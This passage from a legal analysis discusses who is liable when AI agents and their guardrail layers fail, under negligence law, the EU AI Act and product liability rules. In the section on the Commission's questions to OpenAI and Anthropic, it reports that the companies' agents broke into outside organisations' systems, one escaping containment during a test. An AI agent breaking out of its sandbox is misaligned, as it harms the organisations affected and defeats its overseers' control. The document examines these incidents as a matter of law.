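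The vendor could change this through its own marketing. Suppose it gave the firm a badge for its client portal stating that the vendor verified every outgoing payment, and the client chose the firm partly because of it. The vendor would have made a statement to a known group of people to influence them, as the bean weighers did. The client could sue for negligent misrepresentation, and the cap in the firm's contract would not ordinarily bind the client. A vendor that wants to avoid this should be careful about which customers may display its logo and what it promises in the text beside it.

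If the vendor owes the client nothing, the firm is left with its contract, and *Delta* suggests a court may hold it to that contract fairly strictly. The model provider would have similar defences. None of these cases gives the client a reason to pursue the employee.

### The deleted photographs

The owner of the photographs has a better chance against the vendor if a court accepts deleted files as physical harm. In the Restatement, that term refers to damage to people, land and tangible objects. American courts interpreting insurance policies have disagreed about how to treat data. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that the loss of programming from a computer's memory was physical damage, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. A court that followed the second decision would reject the owner's claim under section 324A.

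If the court followed the first, the owner would need one of the three routes. Increased risk fits poorly, since a layer that misses a deletion leaves the photographs no worse off than they would have been without any layer. The second route is arguable if the storage service had made the vendor responsible for stopping destructive actions. The vendor would point to terms that make the customer responsible for backups, and the owner would cite the California decision that a safety consultant need not take over everything.

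Reliance is the owner's most promising route to a claim against the vendor. Suppose the storage service used to ask users to confirm every large deletion but dropped that step after buying the safety layer, and the layer then approved the deletion that destroyed the owner's photographs. The service relied on the vendor's check, and the owner was harmed as a result. Under the approach in *Huggins*, it does not matter that the owner had never heard of the vendor. The owner would still have to prove that the vendor was careless.

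An English court might be harder to persuade. The cargo in *Marc Rich* was clearly physical property, and its owners still lost. The storage service, like the shipowner, had primary responsibility for what was in its care. But shipowners and cargo owners had insured themselves under a settled system, and hardly anybody insures family photographs, so a judge would have some reason to treat the owner of the photographs more generously.

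In either country, the owner would sue the storage service first. The owner would need to sue the vendor mainly if the service had gone out of business or its terms validly limited the claim. The most useful evidence against the vendor might then be an internal email, written when the service bought the layer, explaining why users no longer had to confirm deletions.

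## What the EU AI Act requires of each party

The European Union's AI Act gives companies duties before any harm occurs, based on the role each one plays in supplying or using an AI system. It also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there, so it would cover both an accounting firm in Dublin and the American vendor of its safety layer. In the payment case it requires little of either company, because the Act does not treat paying invoices as a high-risk use.

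### What applies now and what waits until 2027

An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing a person's creditworthiness. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

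The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were behind schedule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, postponed the duties.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding banned practices | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for the new ban on AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images) |
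| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| Documenting general-purpose models | Model providers | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging, log retention, human oversight and supplier agreements for high-risk systems | Providers, deployers and suppliers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
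| Reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Providers | In practice, the same two dates |

The Omnibus did not postpone the article on incident reports. But that article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk take effect on the later dates.

Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after that. If a company puts a hiring agent on the market in November 2027, the rules will apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. The same goes for later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Many agents will probably lose this exemption quickly because companies update them so often, though the Act doesn't settle whether a new model or a new safety layer counts as a significant change of design.

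### Provider, deployer and model provider

A provider is a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The definition in *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, also covers developers of general-purpose models. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority", as the law firm Taylor Wessing quotes the Act, except for personal, non-professional use.

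General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have their own chapter in the Act. A company that supplies one must document it and give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The supplier of a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

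The accounting firm is a deployer because its agent works under its authority. It may also be a provider if it built the agent, since a firm that starts using its own system has put it into service. It is less clear whether a firm that assembles an agent from a platform's ready-made parts has "developed" it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a list of actors that separates companies that fine-tune models and companies that integrate them from model providers and deployers. The Act has no separate role for either group, so a firm that connects a model to a payment tool has to work out which definition it meets.

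For invoices, the answer has little practical effect, because a provider of an ordinary AI system has few duties. It would matter much more if the firm started using the agent to decide which of its clients' individual customers may pay in instalments, based on how likely each person is to pay. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list, so the system would become high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

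| Party | Paying invoices | Assessing individuals' credit, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | No role of their own, because they act for the firm | The same, though the firm may assign them to oversee the agent |
| Accounting firm | Deployer, and perhaps provider | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
| Maker of the agent, if the firm bought it | Provider | No longer its provider, but must help the firm unless it ruled out high-risk use |
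| Model provider | Provider of a general-purpose model | The same, and also a supplier to a high-risk system |
| Guardrail vendor | Usually provider of its own AI system | The same, and also a supplier to a high-risk system |

The agent's original maker would then have to give the firm technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The Omnibus spelled out these items. But the maker has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the maker's terms could therefore leave the firm with all of a provider's duties and no right to the maker's help.

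A deployer can also become a provider by making a "substantial modification" to a system, but only if the system is already high-risk. The original provider must not have planned for the modification in its assessment, and the modification must affect compliance or change the intended purpose. The firm's invoice agent is not high-risk, so the firm could rebuild it completely without triggering this rule.

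Suppose instead that the firm buys a credit-checking agent whose maker relied on a safety layer set to block threats to show that the agent met the Act's requirements. If the firm switches the layer to only recording threats, the firm may have substantially modified the system and become its provider. Lowering the threshold could have the same effect if the maker's assessment had not allowed for it. A maker can prevent disputes about this by listing the settings customers may use.

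In the storage case, the owner of the deleted photographs is not a deployer because their use is personal. The storage service probably is a deployer, but deleting files, like paying invoices, is not a high-risk use. The provider must tell the owner that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but telling them would not have prevented the deletion.

### Whether a safety layer is itself a regulated system

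The Act does not mention guardrail vendors, but most of them are providers because they sell AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A trained detector that scores tool calls meets this definition. A vendor that sells only a fixed list of permitted tools is not a provider, because people wrote all of the list's rules.

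A vendor that provides an ordinary AI system takes on almost no extra duties. It must support its staff's understanding of AI, but it does not have to test the detector to any standard, publish the detector's failure rate or keep a record of its verdicts.

A vendor would have far more obligations if its layer were a high-risk "safety component". The European Parliament and Council narrowed that term to components meant to prevent or reduce "risks to health and safety of persons or property", or whose failure endangers them. A layer that protects bank balances or files might meet this definition if these count as property. To be high-risk, it would also have to be part of a product on the Annex I list that needs an outside assessment, or help run critical infrastructure such as a water supply.

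The Act's narrow definition of a safety component matters for a vendor whose layer checks an agent that opens and closes valves at a waterworks. If the layer is meant to stop commands that would burst a pipe, it looks like a safety component, and the vendor would itself be the provider of a high-risk system. If the layer only filters prompt attacks, the vendor can cite a recital, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, which says that components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify. Many vendors sell one product for both purposes, so marketing it as protection against dangerous actions could have legal consequences that marketing it as a security filter would not.

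The Omnibus mentions guardrails only in a recital about the new ban on AI-generated sexual images. The recital lists "runtime prompt guardrails" among the measures that the provider of an image generator might use to prevent such images. The measures must demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A provider that buys a guardrail from someone else remains responsible for meeting this standard, and the recital places no duty on the vendor.

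### The written agreement under Article 25(4)

In a high-risk system, the vendor is most likely a third-party supplier. Article 25(4) requires the provider of such a system and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

In the credit example, the firm is now the provider, so the vendor would have to agree with it on what information to hand over. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests items including average performance, conditions that make it worse, known vulnerabilities, and the scope of the supplier's testing. It also proposes that a supplier should have to disclose more when its component has a greater effect on the system's risks. By that measure, the vendor of a layer that can block every action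 should disclose a good deal, including the layer's miss rates, which are hard to find in vendors' published contracts.

The Act does not require the agreement to include a warranty, a higher liability cap or an indemnity. A vendor could supply everything the Act requires and still limit its liability to twelve months' fees.

Article 25(4) also connects the vendor with the high-risk system's provider, but the vendor's customer is often only the deployer. If the firm had bought a finished credit-checking agent and added the safety layer itself, the agent's maker would be the provider and might not know about the layer. Schnurr argues that a supplier should have duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. On that reading, the vendor would have no duties to either company under Article 25(4), unless adding the layer had made the firm the provider. The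 article covers components "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, which could support a broader reading, but it doesn't explain how a provider can make an agreement with a supplier it doesn't know about.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless their marketing or conduct showed that they had accepted such uses. The July amendments did not include this recommendation, but they did make breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A small vendor with €2 million in annual turnover would therefore face a fine of at most €60,000.

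The new clause applies to "providers and operators". A vendor with a trained detector is a provider of its own AI system, so it seems to be covered. A company that sells only a fixed list of permitted tools must also sign an agreement, but it is neither a provider nor any other kind of operator under the Act, so it could argue that the fine does not apply to it.

### Free and open-source components

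Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, mainly because a volunteer who publishes a filter online can't negotiate with every company that downloads it. The exception does not cover general-purpose models, so a company that releases one openly must still make an agreement.

The exception applies to each component separately. Suppose the firm's credit agent sends its traffic through Apache APISIX, the open-source gateway described earlier, which calls Lakera's commercial detectors. The firm needs an agreement with Lakera but not with the gateway's developers. If the gateway fails to pass on the arguments of a tool call, the firm has to discover that itself.

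Schnurr points out that many web services are free to use but have no open-source licence, so a free product is not necessarily open source. Under a recital, the exception also does not cover components that a company makes money from, including through paid technical support. A vendor that publishes its detector's code and charges for a hosted version would probably need an agreement with its paying customers.

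Using exempt components does not reduce the firm's duties. The firm would still have to show that its high-risk system is accurate and secure, but the suppliers of those components would not have to help.

### The records a high-risk system must produce

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The records must help to identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act specifies in detail what the records must contain at a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and those records must name the people who checked each result. No such rule exists for a credit agent, so the firm could comply with Article 12 without recording which employee gave an instruction.

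Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "when under their control". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* quotes this wording. Deployers have the same duty for logs under their control. Financial institutions keep theirs with the other records that financial services law requires.

Six months is much shorter than the time people have to sue, which in Ireland is usually six years for a breach of contract. A firm that kept its logs for the minimum period could lawfully have deleted them before its client discovered the fraud. Data protection law may even give it a reason to delete them.

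The limit to logs "under their control" matters even more for a safety layer, which often runs on the vendor's servers. Schnurr notes that a provider typically cannot see the logs of a component it reaches over the internet. The firm would have to keep its own record that it received "allow". It would not have to keep the detector's scores and reasons if it never received them, and the vendor, as only a supplier, has no duty to keep them either. Sphyr could lawfully continue to delete diagnostic reasons after 30 days unless the Article 25(4) agreement said otherwise. The firm should therefore use that agreement to require the vendor to keep its logs and hand them over on request.

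Human oversight produces a different kind of evidence. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can supervise it, and the deployer must assign that work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployer's duties start on the same two dates in 2027 and 2028. An automated safety layer cannot replace these people, since the Act calls for oversight by "natural persons". But the Act does not require a person to approve each action. After a bad decision, an investigator could ask the deployer whom it had assigned, what training that person had, and whether they could have stopped the agent.

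A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. The provider must normally report it within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A $180,000 theft might count as serious harm to property if the agent were high-risk, but the Act sets no monetary threshold.

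The provider must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This rule could preserve the agent as it was on the day of the harm, but it does not bind a guardrail vendor that is only a supplier. The vendor could release a new version of its detector the next day, and nobody could rerun the old one unless the vendor had kept a copy. Schnurr finds no duty on suppliers to help with these investigations beyond whatever Article 25(4) covers.

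None of these rules on logs, retention, oversight or incident reports applies to a system that is not high-risk. A provider must still inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but the theft of a company's money would be hard to fit under any of these. In the payment case, only the model provider might already have to report serious incidents under the Act, and only if its model is one of the most capable. Even then, it would probably never hear about the forged invoice.

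### Whether the roles fit agents

Several scholars doubt that a provider at the end of a long supply chain can comply with the Act alone. An agent may combine several models and choose an outside service while it is running. In one of Schnurr's examples, an agent searches the web through another company's service during a high-risk task. The provider can hardly have signed an agreement with that company beforehand, and the company may not know that an AI agent is using its service. Combining several agents can also create risks that no supplier could have found by testing its own part.

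A similar problem arises if the vendor's detector relies on another company's model. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests the firm should make its own agreement with that company, even though it may not know that company's name.

Schnurr replies that companies can meet these duties jointly by passing information along their existing chain of contracts. The firm would ask the vendor, the vendor would ask its model supplier, and the answer would come back the same way. Each company would deal only with those it already knows, and the chain could adapt when a company changed supplier.

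This is a sensible way to collect test results and warnings about new vulnerabilities, but it works less well after an incident, when the firm needs a particular log before someone deletes it. The request must pass through every contract in the chain, and it can fail if a single supplier has no duty to keep the log. Schnurr accepts that Article 25(4) barely addresses suppliers further up the chain and asks for official guidance. He published the paper with the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series to which several of the centre's members, including Microsoft and Apple, gave support or input. Such companies would benefit from his narrower reading of suppliers' duties, although he states in the paper that the views are his own.

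The Omnibus left the definitions of provider and deployer unchanged. It mentions "agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, in the category for technologies that no other code covers. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for Article 25(4) agreements, which could give small firms a standard clause on keeping a vendor's logs.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

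The first test of the Commission's powers concerns model providers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office thought insufficient. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

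*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies by 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A company whose agent escaped during an internal test of an unreleased model can argue that this exclusion covers the whole event.

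However, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The company could answer that it had planned a simulation, and that the Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The Commission could reply that an agent inside another company's servers has left the simulation, whatever the plan was. The company's argument fits the definition better, but oddly, the worse its containment failed, the more it would need an exclusion meant for contained research. The company would also find it harder to claim the exclusion for a model already on sale.

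The accounting firm could not use this exemption because its agent was already in service. But if the Commission wins the argument, providers of the most capable models will have a stronger reason to keep detailed records of what their agents do during tests.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over agents whose model and system come from the same company or group, such as OpenAI's own agents. The Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and order the company to keep all the data needed to check compliance. National authorities will generally supervise an agent that the accounting firm builds on another company's model.

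### Fines without compensation

The client in the payment case can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. If the authority finds a breach, it can order changes or impose a fine, but the client receives none of the money. Fines that the AI Office imposes on the companies it supervises go into the EU's general budget.

A complaint may not help the client gather evidence either. The AI Office may use the evidence it collects with its new investigative powers only for the purposes of the Act, so a victim's lawyer cannot count on seeing the file. The Office must publish its decisions, including the companies' names and the main findings, but it can leave out confidential information.

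If a lender uses a high-risk system to help decide to refuse someone credit, that person will have a right to ask the lender, as the deployer, to explain the system's role in the decision. The explanation could help them challenge the refusal, but the Act gives them no claim for damages. They would have to sue under another law, where a breach of the Act would matter mainly as evidence, for instance that a product was defective.

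## Product liability laws and bills

The owner of the deleted photographs would receive nothing from a fine under the AI Act, but may be able to claim compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, including software, even if they were careful. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it will not help the accounting firm's client.

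### When and where the directive applies

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left a one-day gap because the old 1985 directive covers only products released before the 9th. The EU corrected the date in May.

The directive requires governments to write its rules into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August; twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a law that would start on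 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

Until a country has a law implementing the directive, an injured person there usually can't enforce the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The person may also be able to sue the government for missing the deadline, but few people would do that over a few hundred euros.

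The product's release date could also make a claim harder, because it affects which directive applies. Suppose the vendor has sold its safety layer in Europe since 2024 and updates it every week. A software update counts as a new release only if it substantially modifies the product, and a routine improvement to a detector probably doesn't. The vendor could therefore argue for years that the old directive applies. Lawyers disputed whether that directive covered software, and it did not list lost data as a separate kind of damage.

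### Who may claim, and for which losses

Only people, not companies, can claim under the EU directive. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for work. According to a recital, pure economic loss should not trigger liability by itself.

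The directive therefore doesn't cover the stolen $180,000. A client that is a company can't claim under it at all, and a self-employed client would have suffered none of the kinds of damage it lists. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about AI agents generally, and reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any financial losses themselves. The client can still bring ordinary claims in contract and negligence, which the directive doesn't affect.

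The photographs fit much better, since the EU gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example of lost data. But the owner can't claim for losing them if they were used even partly for work, such as to advertise a business. The rule for property is less strict, so the owner of a car used for both work and family trips can claim for damage to it.

The directive covers the owner's material losses, such as the cost of recovering the files. If a specialist charges €600 to restore them, the owner can claim the full amount, because the directive, unlike its predecessor, does not exclude the first €500 of property damage. If the owner can restore everything from a free backup, there may be nothing to claim.

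The claim may also be worth very little if nobody can recover the photographs, because family photographs have no market price. The owner has mainly lost memories, which lawyers class as a non-material loss, and the directive leaves compensation for that to national law. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey it updated in August 2026, reports that Germany's draft followed general civil law on this point. German civil law mostly reserves such compensation for injuries to the person, for example to their body, health or freedom, so a German owner could win the case and receive almost nothing.

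### When the vendor or the deployer counts as a manufacturer

Under the directive, software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so a cloud-based safety layer is a product. It also becomes a component when somebody connects it to an agent. The directive treats a "related service" as a component too. This is a digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as the supply of live traffic data to a navigation system. A vendor would therefore gain little by calling its layer a service.

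A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else make it, or sells it under their own name. The storage service is a manufacturer if it built the agent or bought one and put its own brand on it. The agent's manufacturer is also liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or agreed to somebody else doing so.

| How the storage service set up its agent | Manufacturer of the agent | Position of the guardrail vendor |
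|---|---|---|
| Built the agent and connected the layer | Storage service | Liable if a defect in the layer made the agent defective |
| Bought an agent that already included the layer and rebranded it | Storage service and original maker | The same |
| Offers an agent under its maker's name and connected the layer itself | Original maker, which is not liable for the layer unless it agreed to the connection | Liable for a defective layer as a product in its own right |

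In the last arrangement, the storage service may be only a distributor. A distributor is liable under the directive only if the owner cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The storage service could still become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the agent. Adding a safety layer is unlikely to be a substantial modification, because the change must normally increase the risk, but removing a safety layer might be one.

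The model provider can be liable as the maker of a component, but only if the model was defective. If a vendor is based outside the EU, such as in the US or Israel, the owner can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

A manufacturer does not agree to a component just by making the connection possible or recommending certain brands. Microsoft would therefore probably not be liable for a defective safety layer that a customer chose to connect to Copilot Studio, but it could still be liable for a defect in Copilot Studio itself. The EU notes in a recital that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection. A court could apply the same reasoning to an agent that deletes files whenever its safety layer takes more than a second to answer.

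The directive also covers people who develop a product "for their own use" and start using it commercially. An accounting firm that built its own agent would therefore be a manufacturer, although this matters only if the agent causes a kind of damage that the directive covers. Januschewsky, who makes software tools with AI, reasons that the ones nobody else uses are never placed on the market, but the directive still covers such tools if their developer uses them commercially. A firm that only uses somebody else's finished agent does not become a manufacturer.

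### Whether one missed threat makes a safety layer defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and which other products they will use with it. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", Article 7 also requires courts to consider "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose". The EU's example is a smoke alarm, but this factor also fits safety layers closely.

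The owner of the photographs would argue that a single miss is enough, just as a smoke alarm that stays silent while a house burns down is defective however many other fires it has detected. The word "any" supports this reading. The vendor can't avoid liability by warning customers that no security product is perfect, because under the directive a warning does not make a defective product safe. It also doesn't help the vendor much that a stricter setting would have blocked many harmless actions, since the test is about safety, not usefulness.

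The vendor would reply that the failure is only one factor among many. The EU listed the situations in which courts must presume a defect, and a single failure of a safety product is not one of them. Every detector misses something, and the public can't be entitled to expect a detector that no company can make. If each miss proved a defect, every detector on the market would be defective and its vendor would in effect be an insurer.

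The vendor's reading of the law seems better, but the smoke alarm comparison still helps the owner. A silent alarm is often one bad unit from a good production line, whereas a safety layer that misses a particular tool call will probably miss it for every customer with the same settings. The court therefore has to judge the layer's design, and would want to know how obvious the threat was. If the owner asked the agent to rename a folder and the agent proposed deleting 40,000 photographs, a layer that couldn't stop this would be like an alarm that stays silent in a room full of smoke. But if an attacker had hidden the instruction to delete them in a way that no researcher had seen before, one miss would prove very little.

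The vendor's description of the product also matters, because whether a layer failed depends on what it was meant to do. A vendor that sells protection against destructive actions will find it hard to explain why its layer missed a deletion, while one that sells a filter for offensive language can say the product was not meant to stop deletions.

The cost to the vendor may be smaller than the insurance argument implies, at least for lost data. Suppose a layer faced 1,000 harmful deletions a year and stopped 980. If the owners affected by the other 20 could each recover €600, the vendor would owe €12,000, even if every miss counted as a defect. The vendor would owe much more if the agent controlled something that could injure people.

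No court has yet applied this factor to an AI safety layer. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to decide when software errors lead to compensation at all.

### Getting the records and proving the claim

The owner must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the companies hold most of the evidence. Under Article 9, once the owner has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. A copy of the conversation with the agent and proof that the files are gone might be enough to make the claim plausible. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the vendor's detection rules.

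The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during ordinary use. The EU's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that deletes photographs nobody asked it to delete fits fairly well. It is harder to call the layer's mistake, returning "allow", an obvious malfunction, so the owner has a simpler claim against the agent's manufacturer than against the vendor.

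Once the owner establishes a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. Lost files are a typical result of a layer that can't recognise deletions.

A further presumption applies to technically complex cases. If the owner would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, the owner only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The EU gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as one example of such difficulty. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may make this presumption easier to use there, but it is unclear whether the directive allows that wording.

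The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. A vendor might do so with a trace showing that its detector had recognised the deletion but that the storage service had left the layer in a mode that only records threats. Good records can therefore help a vendor's defence, though they can also be used as evidence against it.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant still has. A vendor that routinely deleted its diagnostic reasons after 30 days would have nothing to hand over, and the directive does not settle whether a court may treat that as a refusal. A recital in the directive supports a presumption of defect where a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act does not require logs from an ordinary photo storage agent. The disclosure rule also applies only to defendants, so an owner who sues the storage service alone may not get the vendor's logs and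 has good reason to sue both.

Differences between national drafts could affect what an investigator receives. According to Covington, Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into new documents, such as a timeline of the agent's actions. Finland's draft limits courts to deciding how the company presents evidence that already exists.

### Defences and recourse

A component maker has a defence if the product's defect comes from the product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker. The vendor could use this defence if the storage service insisted on the most lenient threshold against the vendor's advice, or if the storage service's gateway never sent the layer the details of tool calls.

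Manufacturers can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of a safety update that it should have supplied. A vendor that updates its detectors remotely would therefore be responsible for an update that made them worse.

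The vendor might argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This "development risk" defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a vendor can't rely on its own staff's ignorance of a published attack. Countries can exclude the defence. Finland's draft does so, while Germany has kept it.

A manufacturer owes the owner just as much when an attacker was involved, but may owe less if the owner was careless, for example by ignoring a clear request to confirm the deletion. The owner has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and generally no more than ten years from the product's release.

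If the vendor and the storage service are both liable, the owner can recover the full loss from either one. A contract can't limit what the owner receives, but the directive does not stop the two companies from limiting what they owe each other. Suppose a faulty detector update lets an agent delete the files of 2,000 owners, costing each €600, or €1.2 million in all. If they all claim from the storage service and the vendor's contract caps its liability to the service at €24,000, the service bears the remaining €1,176,000. If they all sue the vendor instead, it has to pay the full €1.2 million despite the cap before seeking any contribution from the storage service.

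Under Article 12, a software vendor with fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or assets can also agree with the agent's manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek to recover anything from the vendor. Germany and Slovakia left this rule out of their drafts. The German government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

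### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a second law for cases like the stolen payment. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The directive would have made negligence claims easier to prove. It would have applied to companies as well as people, and to any loss that national law already compensated, including financial loss.

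The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before the victim had sued. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did or failed to do, if this was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only where the causal link would have been excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

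The proposal would have done little for the accounting firm's client, even though a safety layer that fails to block a payment fits the words "failed to do" well. The disclosure rule would not have applied, because paying invoices is not a high-risk use. The client would also have had to prove that the vendor was at fault and had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of loss. The proposal made causation easier to prove but left duty to national law, and duty is the weakest part of the client's claim against the vendor. In Germany, for example, the general law of negligence does not usually protect people against purely financial loss.

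Some members of the European Parliament want to bring the proposal back. In a debate in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems have strengthened the case for new rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says that several members see gaps in the law's protection when companies' experiments cause harm. Many of the victims would be businesses, which can't claim under the new product liability directive. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

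### California's ban on blaming the AI

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges still disagree about when software is a product, although the judge in *Garcia* treated a chatbot app as one. Even if the software counts as a product, the economic loss rule would usually bar a product liability claim for the stolen $180,000.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law would cover the accounting firm and the model provider. It would also cover the vendor, because the vendor's detector is itself an AI system.

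AB 316 does not make anyone liable who wasn't before. The client must still prove a duty, a breach and causation, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The statute would prevent the firm from arguing that the agent caused the harm by itself, but the firm could still argue that the vendor had carelessly released a faulty detector. It could also cite the safety layer as evidence that it took reasonable care.

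### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Victims suing over such a defect would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

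The bill defines harm to include financial injury, so the accounting firm's client could use it to claim the stolen $180,000, a loss the EU directive excludes. The bill also defines an AI system broadly enough to cover a detector that scores tool calls. The client would still have to show that the layer was defective, and the vendor would answer that the layer had worked as its manual described.

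A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting liability in their contracts with deployers. If a court applied this rule to the vendor's cap of twelve months' fees, the firm might recover far more than $24,000. The vendor would argue that a cap between two businesses is reasonable, which judges would decide under the bill.

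The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It lapses on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless Congress passes it first. Durbin is retiring from the Senate on the same day, so someone else would have to lead a new attempt.

### Whether outside approval should reduce liability

Other bills would protect AI companies that accept some form of scrutiny. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate at the time of an injury would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year, and its legislative session has since ended.

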